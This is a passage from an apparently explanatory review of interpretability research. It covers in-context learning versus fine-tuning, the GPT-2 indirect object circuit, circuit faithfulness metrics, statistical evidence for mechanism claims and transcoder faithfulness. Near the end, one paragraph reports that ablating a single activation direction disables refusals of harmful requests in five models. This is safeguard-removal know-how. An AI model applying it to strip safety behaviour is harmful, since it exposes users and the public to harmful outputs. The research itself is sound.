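| SimAM-Δ | 0.267 | 0.336 |

The variant matched in-context learning better on every measure except the original SimAM, although on AGNews it did worse on both unnormalised SimAOU and SimAM-Δ. Deutch and colleagues interpret the improvement cautiously because the scores are still low and the variant's gradients are much larger, which might raise the scores for reasons unrelated to layer causality. They used one model, did not tune the settings for the variant, and measured only one kind of correspondence, in which every layer performs its own gradient descent.

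The comparison also needs a control that applies the layer-causal variant to untrained models. Their current scores come from ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the variant would raise an untrained model's scores by the same amount.

### Evidence from other pretrained models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent from the claim that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The regression studies support the first claim, but Dai and colleagues' argument depends on the second.

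Shen and colleagues' main argument is about the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, whereas language models often answer differently when someone reorders the prompt. Deutch and colleagues reply that fine-tuning on one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, also depends on order. Shen and colleagues tested this kind of fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, using ten orderings of eight news examples, and found that in-context learning was still much more sensitive to order. But they first measured the fine-tuned models after 20 passes through the examples, and found that these models become less sensitive to order with further training, so the experiment doesn't test Dai and colleagues' single pass.

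Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting with those after fine-tuning. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. The gap remained when they fine-tuned only the value weights of one layer, as a guess at where an inner model might be, though they could not search every possible part of the network. However, the lists from most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates and training lengths also overlapped little. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that a prompt doesn't act like fine-tuning.

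Prompting and fine-tuning were most similar when the model was given a single example. In that case, some version of fine-tuning had about the same accuracy as prompting on every dataset, but it was a different version for each dataset, and the output probabilities still differed. Shen and colleagues accept that a universal equivalence may be too strong a hypothesis, and that an equivalence limited to certain tasks or numbers of examples might be more reasonable.

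Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared internal values in Llama and Mistral models answering multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They fine-tuned the models to about the accuracy the models reached with five examples in the prompt. With examples, early layers grouped the questions by subject. This grouping scored 0.82 in Llama-3-8B, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, compared with less than 0.27 without examples. Fine-tuning instead made later layers group questions by the letter of the answer. The difference may partly reflect the prompts, since the examples came from a pool organised by subject and could reveal the subject.

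In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) found that activations after prompting and after fine-tuning were most alike near the start and end of Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models, and least alike in the middle. (Mishra and Khashabi also co-wrote the LLaMA study.) The team then trained models to reproduce the activations that a prompt produces, and afterwards fine-tuned the models as usual. With four examples, the extra training raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy on SST2 from 65.2% to 90.4%. It should have added little if ordinary fine-tuning already produced the same internal changes as a prompt.

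### A weight change that always exists

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a weaker equivalence without removing softmax. Let *a* be an attention layer's output without the examples, *b* its output with them, and *W* the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows. In the simplest version of their result, adding

Δ*W* = *W*(*b* − *a*)*a*ᵀ/‖*a*‖²

to *W* has exactly the same effect as the examples, because (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wb*. With single numbers, if *W* = 4, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, then Δ*W* = 2, and both 6 × 2 and 4 × 3 equal 12. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the kind of layer used in Google's Gemma models.

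This equivalence is between outputs, and Dherin and colleagues say that the network never performs the computation with changed weights. The formula holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. They also write the weight changes as steps of gradient descent, but point out that any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written this way with a suitable choice of loss.

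The formula also gives a different Δ*W* for each query, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights once for all queries. A claim closer to Dai and colleagues' would be that one fixed change can replace the examples for every query. Dherin and colleagues tested this in a one-layer transformer trained on regression by fitting a single change to up to 100 queries. As they used more queries, the changed model's predictions on new ones approached those of the original model with the examples in its prompt. This supports treating a prompt as approximately equivalent to a fixed weight change, at least in that small network. However, because the change was fitted to the model's own behaviour, the result doesn't show that gradient descent on the examples would produce it.

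## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2

Dai and colleagues compared whole attention layers, so even a high score would not have shown what each part of the model does. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) makes a much more specific claim: it picks out 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and describes what each group of heads contributes to completing one kind of sentence.

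An example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates of this kind and filled them with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

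A simple algorithm solves the task in three steps: find all the names so far, remove any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that their 26 heads carry out this algorithm.

### How the circuit gets to "Mary"

The heads fall into seven classes. Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Claimed role in the example |
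| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", find the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", find "went" and add to the position signal |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", collect the signal and turn attention away from "John" |
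| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the Name Mover Heads are disabled |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The circuit detects the repeated name in two ways. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The other way uses induction heads, which normally continue a repeated sequence and so would make "went" more likely after the second "John". In this circuit they supply information about where "John" appeared before, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

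The S-Inhibition Heads (S for "subject") bring this information to the last word, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John" and therefore mostly to "Mary". To check that the Name Mover Heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for various names through each head's weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

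"Interpretability in the Wild" identified the circuit's attention heads by working back from the output using path patching. This method takes one head's output from a prompt with three unrelated names and feeds it to a chosen later part of the network, while holding all other heads at their original values. If this lowers the logit difference, the head matters to that later part. The first round revealed the Name Mover Heads, the second the heads that direct their attention, and later rounds continued backward in the same way.

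The three-step algorithm doesn't specify whether the S-Inhibition Heads pass on the name "John" or the position where "John" first appeared. On ordinary prompts, both signals always point to the same word. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. For example, a prompt with new names in the same arrangement preserves the position signal but makes the name signal random. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

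| Name signal | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", while reversing the name signal alone only halves its preference for "Mary". So the network rules out "John" mostly by where the name appears in the sentence, and less by the name itself. These results are much better evidence about the mechanism than the model's correct answers, because a network that passed on only the name would give the same answers on ordinary prompts.

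The account omits the MLPs. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together left the model unable to do the task. These MLPs therefore do something necessary that the three steps don't describe.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it, which means replacing each head's output with its average over a set of prompts. These prompts used the same template but three unrelated names. The ablation therefore removes information about which name is repeated but keeps whatever the prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

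**Faithfulness** here means agreement between the circuit's outputs and the full model's. The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of it. A simpler circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads, and none of the Backup or Negative Name Mover Heads, came within 0.1. Wang and colleagues describe the two circuits as comparable, but on faithfulness alone, the smaller one would be preferable.

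**Completeness** is meant to detect parts that the circuit leaves out. Suppose a model has two identical parts, each of which can do the task alone. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful, though it misses half the mechanism. Disabling that part breaks the circuit but not the model, which still has the other part. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *C* the circuit and *M* the full model. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, the gap |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small.

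GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads. They suspect the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

With the backups included, the gaps were small when *K* was a random set or a whole class of heads. The 13-head circuit did clearly worse on these tests. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets with the largest gaps, the gap for the full circuit reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference (the faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence). Their search also found similarly large gaps for the 13-head circuit. The full circuit is therefore incomplete by their own definition. The sets found by the search combine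 heads from several classes in ways they could not interpret.

**Minimality** requires every head to be useful. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter, then measured the effect of removing that head as well. In every case, removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is a weak test, since the researchers could choose a different set for each head.

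The researchers also used the circuit to predict mistakes on new inputs. If the model relies on finding a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. So they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. On these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence was not enough to explain the errors.

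The prediction was right about the direction of the effect. But on these prompts the three-step algorithm would remove both names and leave nothing to output, while the model still preferred the right name on 77% of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand what happens in these cases, and that someone could have thought of the prompts without knowing about the circuit. Makou and colleagues mention a later study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs.

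### One circuit under several tests

The 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues disabled the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then tested the indirect object circuit in several ways, still scoring it by the percentage of the model's logit difference that it recovers.

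| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87% |
| Disable connections outside the circuit instead of heads outside it | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from another prompt with unrelated names instead of an average | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only when disabling heads |
| Make no distinction between token positions | Lower |
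| Average over more prompts when disabling heads | Higher |
| Test only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than for the opposite order |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

A score over 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, so it is a mismatch, as a score below 100% would be. Miller and colleagues find this result concerning because the test that produced it corresponds most closely to the claim by Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions.

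The last row of the table involves only arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives a recovery of 100%. Calculating recovery for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The circuit matches the model on neither prompt, which the first method hides. In the real data, some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

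One reason might be that different prompts use somewhat different circuits. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced this task one prompt at a time and found that the circuits fell into families.

Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they set the whole network to average activations, it answered about a third of the prompts correctly, the rate expected by chance. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because those activations favour a wrong answer. The same circuit score therefore means different things in the two tests.

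They argue that choosing an ablation is part of defining the task. Researchers should replace activations with zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If the circuit only needs to explain which name the model chooses, researchers should use average activations, which preserve the information that a name comes next.

In the compiled network that computes the fraction of x's, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, while replacing them with zeros destroys information the program needs. Conmy and colleagues included this connection in the correct circuit but searched for the circuit by swapping in activations from other inputs, so ACDC could not find the connection. When Miller and colleagues took as correct the circuit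 that fits this kind of swap, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly. So ACDC's poor results in the original test reflected a mismatch between two definitions of the circuit.

### A common benchmark and circuits that only look different

*MIB* tests methods on the same four tasks and five models so that they can be compared. One track tests how well methods identify the components and connections that matter to a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on the benchmark, describes the scoring. Entrants submit circuits of several sizes, or a ranking of components, and the score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method can't score well merely because its developers chose a favourable size.

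Submissions to the other track specify the location of a variable and a map from the activations there to more interpretable features. An interchange intervention test then changes the variable through this map and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. Competition entrants later improved substantially on these results with non-linear methods, but the gains are hard to interpret because non-linear maps can also align with untrained networks on the indirect object task.

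A shared benchmark makes it fair to compare two methods, since everyone now uses the same definition of faithfulness. But Miller and colleagues' argument still applies, because a circuit that scores well under this definition might score badly under another reasonable one.

Makou and colleagues found that differently structured copying circuits in Pythia models do the same job, and they call this "phantom specialization". Circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger than those for common ones, which might suggest a separate mechanism for rare words. But ACDC also found different circuits when they reran it on the same band of token frequency, and these too worked equally well.

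Makou and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy. If two connections can do the same job, a method that deletes connections one at a time must keep one, and small differences in the prompts can determine which. The Backup Name Mover Heads are a clear example in GPT-2 small. Makou and colleagues therefore recommend extracting a circuit several times, keeping the connections that most runs agree on, and testing whether a circuit found under one condition works under another.

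They also compared two ways of running a circuit. One keeps every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, and the other keeps only the connections that ACDC selected. The first gave accuracies up to 0.85 higher, where 1 would be perfect, and hid the differences between circuits. But Miller and colleagues found that, for the indirect object circuit, keeping only the selected connections raised the score to well over 100%. So no simple correction converts one kind of score to the other.

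### How much evidence a claim needs

These studies show how a score changes with the test. Another problem is that every score comes from a limited number of prompts. The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism with a chosen risk of error.

They start with all the mechanisms that would make the claim false and look for the one that is hardest to distinguish from the real mechanism. The information distance, *D*∗, measures how much evidence each trial gives against that closest rival, on average:

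*D*∗ = max over *w* of [ min over rivals of Σ *wₐ* KL(*Pₐ* ‖ *Qₐ*) ].

Here *a* is a type of experiment, *wₐ* is the share of trials that use it, and *Pₐ* and *Qₐ* are the distributions of its results under the real mechanism and the rival. The KL divergence between these distributions is larger when they are easier to tell apart. The researcher chooses the mix of experiments that best distinguishes the real mechanism (the maximum) from the rival most similar to it (the minimum).

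If *α* is the permitted probability of asserting a false claim, a procedure that is sure to confirm the true claim eventually needs an average of at least

log(1/*α*) / *D*∗

trials. With *α* = 0.05, the numerator is about 3. If *D*∗ is 0, no amount of data is enough. He and colleagues also give a procedure whose cost approaches this minimum as *α* gets smaller, even if the researcher knows nothing about the mechanism in advance.

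For example, suppose we claim that an intervention works on more than 90% of prompts, and its true rate is 97.3%. The closest alternative is a mechanism in which it works on exactly 90%. *D*∗ is then 0.973 × log(0.973/0.9) + 0.027 × log(0.027/0.1) = 0.041, so we need about 74 trials on average. If the true rate were 90.5%, we would need about 21,000. Halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

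### Two networks that outputs cannot separate

He and colleagues built a pair of networks for which *D*∗ is exactly zero if researchers look only at outputs. In the first, each of four units switches on if an odd number of the other three were on one step earlier, with occasional errors. The second is a chain in which each unit after the first noisily copies the unit before it. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 in the first network and unit 3 in the chain.

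In the first network, the starting value of unit 1 reaches the output through each of the other three units. The starting values of units 2, 3 and 4 each reach the output by two routes, and two flips cancel, so they have no effect. The output is therefore a noisy copy of the input, as in the chain. He and colleagues chose the chain's error rate so that the output equals the input 57.8% of the time in both.

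Input–output trials at this delay cannot distinguish the networks, however many are run. But after one step, unit 2 depends on three units in the first network and on only one in the chain. Recording unit 2 alone takes about 17 trials to reach expected odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network, and recording all four units takes about four trials.

The outputs are identical only at a delay of two steps, and they differ after one or three. The example is still relevant more generally, because He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every network with loops has a loop-free counterpart that gives the same outputs at that delay. The counterpart contains a separate copy of every unit for each time step.

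Recording some of the internal values may not be enough either. In a related five-unit network, the recordings depend only on the product of the two hidden units' fidelities, where 0 is a coin flip and 1 is a perfect unit. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore produce the same data as 0.64 and 0.5, no matter how long the researcher records. A single intervention on one hidden unit distinguishes the two cases.

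This theory applies to claims that are true of some networks and false of others. It can't help us choose between the OR and AND formulas for the hand-built XOR network, because both formulas describe the same network.

### Two heads or three

He and colleagues then returned to the indirect object task. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which of the two names is repeated, so "John gave a drink to" in one becomes "Mary gave a drink to" in the other. They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last word with those from the second. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer, and the success rate is the IIA for that set of heads. Circuit size here means the smallest number of heads whose IIA exceeds a threshold, such as 90%.

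One study compared GPT-2 small with five models of almost the same architecture, trained at Stanford with one recipe and different random seeds. All six ranked the right name above the wrong one on at least 98.9% of prompts. For each model, the study picked the 14 most influential attention heads and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

| Model | Best IIA with one head | With two | With three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
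| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

GPT-2 small needs three heads at the 90% threshold, and each of the other models needs two. He and colleagues also tested all 144 heads individually and in every pair, in case limiting the pool to 14 had excluded a smaller circuit. In each seed model, exactly one pair was sufficient.

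GPT-2 small differs greatly from the five seed models, since its best pair of heads works on less than half the prompts. But it was also trained differently, so the random seed may not be the cause. The five seed models differ from one another only at the 95% threshold, where some of the gaps are small. In one of them, the best pair's IIA moved between 93.7% and 96.3% during the second half of training, so the circuit size went from two to three and back to two. This doesn't show that the model changed its algorithm twice.

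The three heads in GPT-2 small are 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, all S-Inhibition Heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. This independent search therefore supports the claim that those heads carry the information about the repeated name. It doesn't show that three heads can replace the circuit's 26, because the rest of the network keeps running during He and colleagues' swaps, and the Name Mover Heads still have to read the signal and copy the right name.

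The result also doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. Changing the repeated name changes both the name signal and the position signal, so a successful swap doesn't show which signal the heads pass on. A network that rules out names and one that rules out positions could both produce this result with the same three heads. Wang and colleagues could tell the two apart only because they designed prompts in which the signals conflicted.

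### Claims registered in advance

For a larger test, He and colleagues used seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. Besides the indirect object task, they tested recall of capital cities and a multiple-choice task based on one in MIB. They first searched for promising sets of heads. They then recorded their claims, and the resources they expected to need to confirm each one, before running the final interventions on newly drawn prompts.

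Each claim had the form "some set of at most *k* heads has an IIA above this threshold". The procedure confirmed 220 of the 223 claims tested, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the confirmed claims, and the range was designed to cover 80% of outcomes. Every confirmed set exceeded its threshold again on further prompts.

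The three failures all involved a 98% threshold in the smallest model. The sets that the procedure tested most had success rates between 98.04% and 98.10%, too close to the threshold to settle within the limit of 200,000 interventions. The claims in these three cases may well be true.

Of the 223 claims, 220 were confirmed, but this 99% rate may not hold for claims about circuits in general, because the researchers registered a claim only if a pilot study had already found a set that beat the threshold by more than 0.2 percentage points. The claims also overlap, because they covered seven thresholds and two circuit sizes for each combination of model and task. For example, a set of three heads that passes at 95% also passes at 90%, and it also makes the claim about "at most four heads" true. The experiment is better evidence that researchers can predict how much work it takes to check such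 a claim.

The procedure improves on ordinary practice mainly by accounting for the search. If researchers test hundreds of sets on the same 100 prompts and report the best, some set will probably do well by luck. He and colleagues ran such searches in the six GPT-2-style models, testing claims that were false by half a percentage point. The usual method accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their procedure accepted none in 3,600 tests.

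Showing that no smaller circuit exists takes far more computation than finding one that works, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing all pairs of heads in a model took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower limits on circuit size were equal, which gave the exact size at the 90% threshold. For example, recalling capitals took exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but three in both the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions.

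These claims avoid some of the problems with learned alignment maps, because He and colleagues swapped whole heads and didn't fit a rotation. In one check on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, swapping random sets of two to nine heads worked only about 1% of the time. But researchers can run enough swaps to be almost sure that two heads carry the answer to "What is the capital of France?" at the last word, and still not know how the model retrieved "Paris" or what form the information takes in those heads, because the swaps don't test either question.

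The same is true of the claim, tested by He and colleagues, that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. In five models that refused between 65% and 91% of such requests, removing the direction reduced refusals to 1.4% or less. Adding a similar direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. Confirming that removal works on more than 90% of harmful requests took at most 200 trials per model. This is strong evidence that refusal depends on the direction, and it would be enough for someone who wants to know whether an attacker with access to the weights could disable refusals. It doesn't show how the model recognises a harmful request.

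## Transcoders that reproduce a layer by other means

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect object task contains only attention heads, although GPT-2 small can't do the task without its MLPs. MLPs are harder to describe than heads because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second, more readable network to stand in for part of the model, and describe the stand-in instead. Their findings apply to the model only if the two networks work the same way.

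### Two kinds of replacement network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reproduce its input, a vector of activations. Its hidden layer is much wider than the vector (one SAE for GPT-2 has 24,576 hidden units for a vector of 768 numbers), but training penalises activity there, so only a small share of the units are active for any input. Researchers call the hidden units features. Each feature adds a fixed vector to the output in proportion to its activation, so the SAE expresses the activations as a sum of a few vectors. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise, such as French text or a date.

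A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP and tries to produce the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define its features *z* and its output *TC* as

*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) and *TC*(*x*) = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

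‖*MLP*(*x*) − *TC*(*x*)‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁.

The first term is the error in the output, the second is the total activation of the features, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Neither term depends on how the MLP computes its output.

Olah argues that a transcoder is a riskier kind of explanation than an SAE because it describes a computation rather than a representation. If an SAE's features are understandable and add up to the activations, it correctly describes what the activations contain, whatever the model does with them. A transcoder can have understandable features and a low error on ordinary text and still be wrong about how the layer works, in which case its outputs may differ from the layer's on unusual inputs. Olah admits that he underestimated how much this difference mattered when researchers adopted transcoders in 2024. Transcoders appealed to researchers because they made it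 easy to calculate the effect of one feature on a later one, which lets researchers draw attribution graphs that trace an answer back through the features.

Transcoders do well when the layer has the form they assume. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders and SAEs on a network designed so that each MLP's output is a sum of a few known vectors. The SAE's error was 3.8 times the transcoder's, and the average similarity between the true vectors and the closest recovered ones was 53% higher for the transcoder.

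### A feature the layer never had

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can go wrong. The true layer computes the absolute value of each input coordinate as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), using one neuron for positive values and one for negative. Each coordinate of the training data is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same neurons as the layer.

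Olah then replaced 5% of the training data with copies of a single point *p*, which has 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 in the rest. The layer stayed the same, but the transcoder learned a new feature that detects *p* and outputs *p*. Its features for the first three coordinates also rotated so that they stay off at *p*. Handling this common input with one active feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty. How much the transcoder memorised depended on the product of the repeated point's frequency and the penalty's strength.

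With four coordinates, *p* is [1,1,1,0], and one such feature is *p* × ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2). At *p*, the layer computes 1 + 0 for each of the first three coordinates and 0 for the last, so it outputs [1,1,1,0]. The transcoder's feature computes 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1 and multiplies it by *p*, which gives the same output. The table shows what happens when the input moves slightly away from *p*, assuming the transcoder's other features stay off.

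| Comparison | True layer | Transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output at [1,1,1,0] | [1,1,1,0] | [1,1,1,0] |
| Rate of change as *x*₁ increases | [1,0,0,0] | [1,1,1,0] |
| Rate of change as *x*₂ increases | [0,1,0,0] | [1,1,1,0] |
| Rate of change as *x*₃ increases | [0,0,1,0] | [1,1,1,0] |
| Output at [1,0.9,1,0] | [1,0.9,1,0] | [0.9,0.9,0.9,0] |

Each output of the layer depends only on its own input. The transcoder computes each of its first three outputs from all three inputs, so an attribution graph would show connections that don't exist in the layer.

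Olah calls these results very preliminary and asks readers to have little confidence in them. They do show that training can miss a faithful solution that is easy to learn. Text also contains many repeated passages, such as licences and famous quotations. But language models very likely memorise some of these themselves, and a feature that recognises a memorised passage would then be correct.

### Matching the derivatives

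The rates of change in the table are columns of the Jacobian, a grid of numbers that records how much each output changes with each input. (The absolute value has no derivative at 0, so we can count the fourth column as zero in both networks.) Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the transcoder's training loss for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖*J*(MLP) − *J*(transcoder)‖²,

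where the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between entries. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6.

For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, each Jacobian has 589,824 entries, which is too many to compute at every training step. Olah instead multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector *v* and compares the results. The product *Jv* is the change in the output when the input moves slightly along *v*, and computing it takes little more work than running the network. The squared difference, averaged over many random directions, is proportional to the full penalty.

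We can check this by hand if each entry of *v* is randomly +1 or −1. Ignoring signs, the difference between the two products has the entries *v*₂ + *v*₃, *v*₁ + *v*₃, *v*₁ + *v*₂ and 0. If the first three entries of *v* have the same sign, which happens in two of the eight sign combinations, their squares add up to 12. In the other six, they add up to 4. The average is 6, the same as the full penalty.

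In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the feature that recognised *p*, although the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated. It has several limits:

- **A transcoder can cheat.** A feature such as ReLU(100*x* − 99.9) has an activation of only 0.1 at *x* = 1 but a slope of 100. Training can use features like this to correct the Jacobian at almost no cost in sparsity. Olah saw this happen and reduced it with a penalty that comes closer to counting the active features than to adding up their activations.
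- **A perfect match may be undesirable.** Olah believes that language models spread each feature over several neurons, which also help to represent other features. If one feature uses ten neurons, the Jacobian should have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other jobs. A good transcoder would ignore the small ones.
- **Derivatives describe the function only near the inputs tested.** Between −1 and 1, the formula 2ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(1 − *x*) − 1 has the same value and slope as the absolute value, so Jacobian matching on Olah's data would accept it. At *x* = 2 it gives 3. The sparsity penalty would probably reject it, because ReLU(1 − *x*) is on for almost every input, but that is a preference for simpler explanations rather than evidence about the layer.

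### How real transcoders compare

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured the cosine similarity between Jacobians in transcoders for language models. A similarity of 1 means the two Jacobians are proportional. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3.

Even this agreement came mostly from features that copy the MLP's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In 13 publicly available transcoders, neuron features were a minority of the features but accounted for around half of the feature activations in later layers. On their own, they matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as the whole transcoder did, while the remaining features together reached only about 0.05.

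The other features also depended more on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Most of the features that appeared in both transcoders were neuron features, except in the widest pairs, where about half were. Of the million features in a transcoder of that width, only about 22,000 reappeared in its partner.

In another experiment, each feature began training with a neuron's input direction. By the end, 92% of the features still resembled a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The loss was about the same, so two transcoders can reproduce a layer about equally well but divide up its work very differently.

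The features that don't match neurons may still be informative about representation. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to text containing the phrase, while the best neuron almost never did. They are unsure whether the model represents the phrases this way.

The score of 0.3 is hard to judge on its own, because Olah's argument implies that even a good transcoder shouldn't reach 1. The difference between 0.3 and 0.05 is more informative. But Shabalin and Piotrowski compared only derivatives and did not check how the features respond to interventions.

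They also compared transcoders with a simpler replacement, which keeps only the most active neurons and applies a trained linear correction to their combined output. It reproduced the MLP's output much less accurately than a transcoder did, but inserting it into the model changed the next-token probabilities less. Which replacement is more faithful therefore depends on whether researchers measure faithfulness by the layer's output or the model's.

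### Two steps replaced by one

Some researchers use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to every later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives an example in which this ability to write to later layers hides a step of the computation. A hand-built network computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons, one for each way an XOR can be true. The neuron in the second layer adds their outputs and subtracts 1, so it is positive only if both XORs are true.

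The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output of both layers on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features detected the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. In the real network, the second layer must compute the answer from the first layer's results, and removing its neuron destroys the answer. Matching the values after every layer did not ensure a matching mechanism, because the transcoder could calculate the second layer's output without using the first layer's results.

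The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because letting an active feature write to another layer adds much less to the penalty than activating a new feature. There are signs of the same shortcut in GPT-2 small, where the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Similarly trained single-layer transcoders did not show this pattern. The evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2. One commenter suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1, where the two methods might give different results.

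### Guarantees around a sentence

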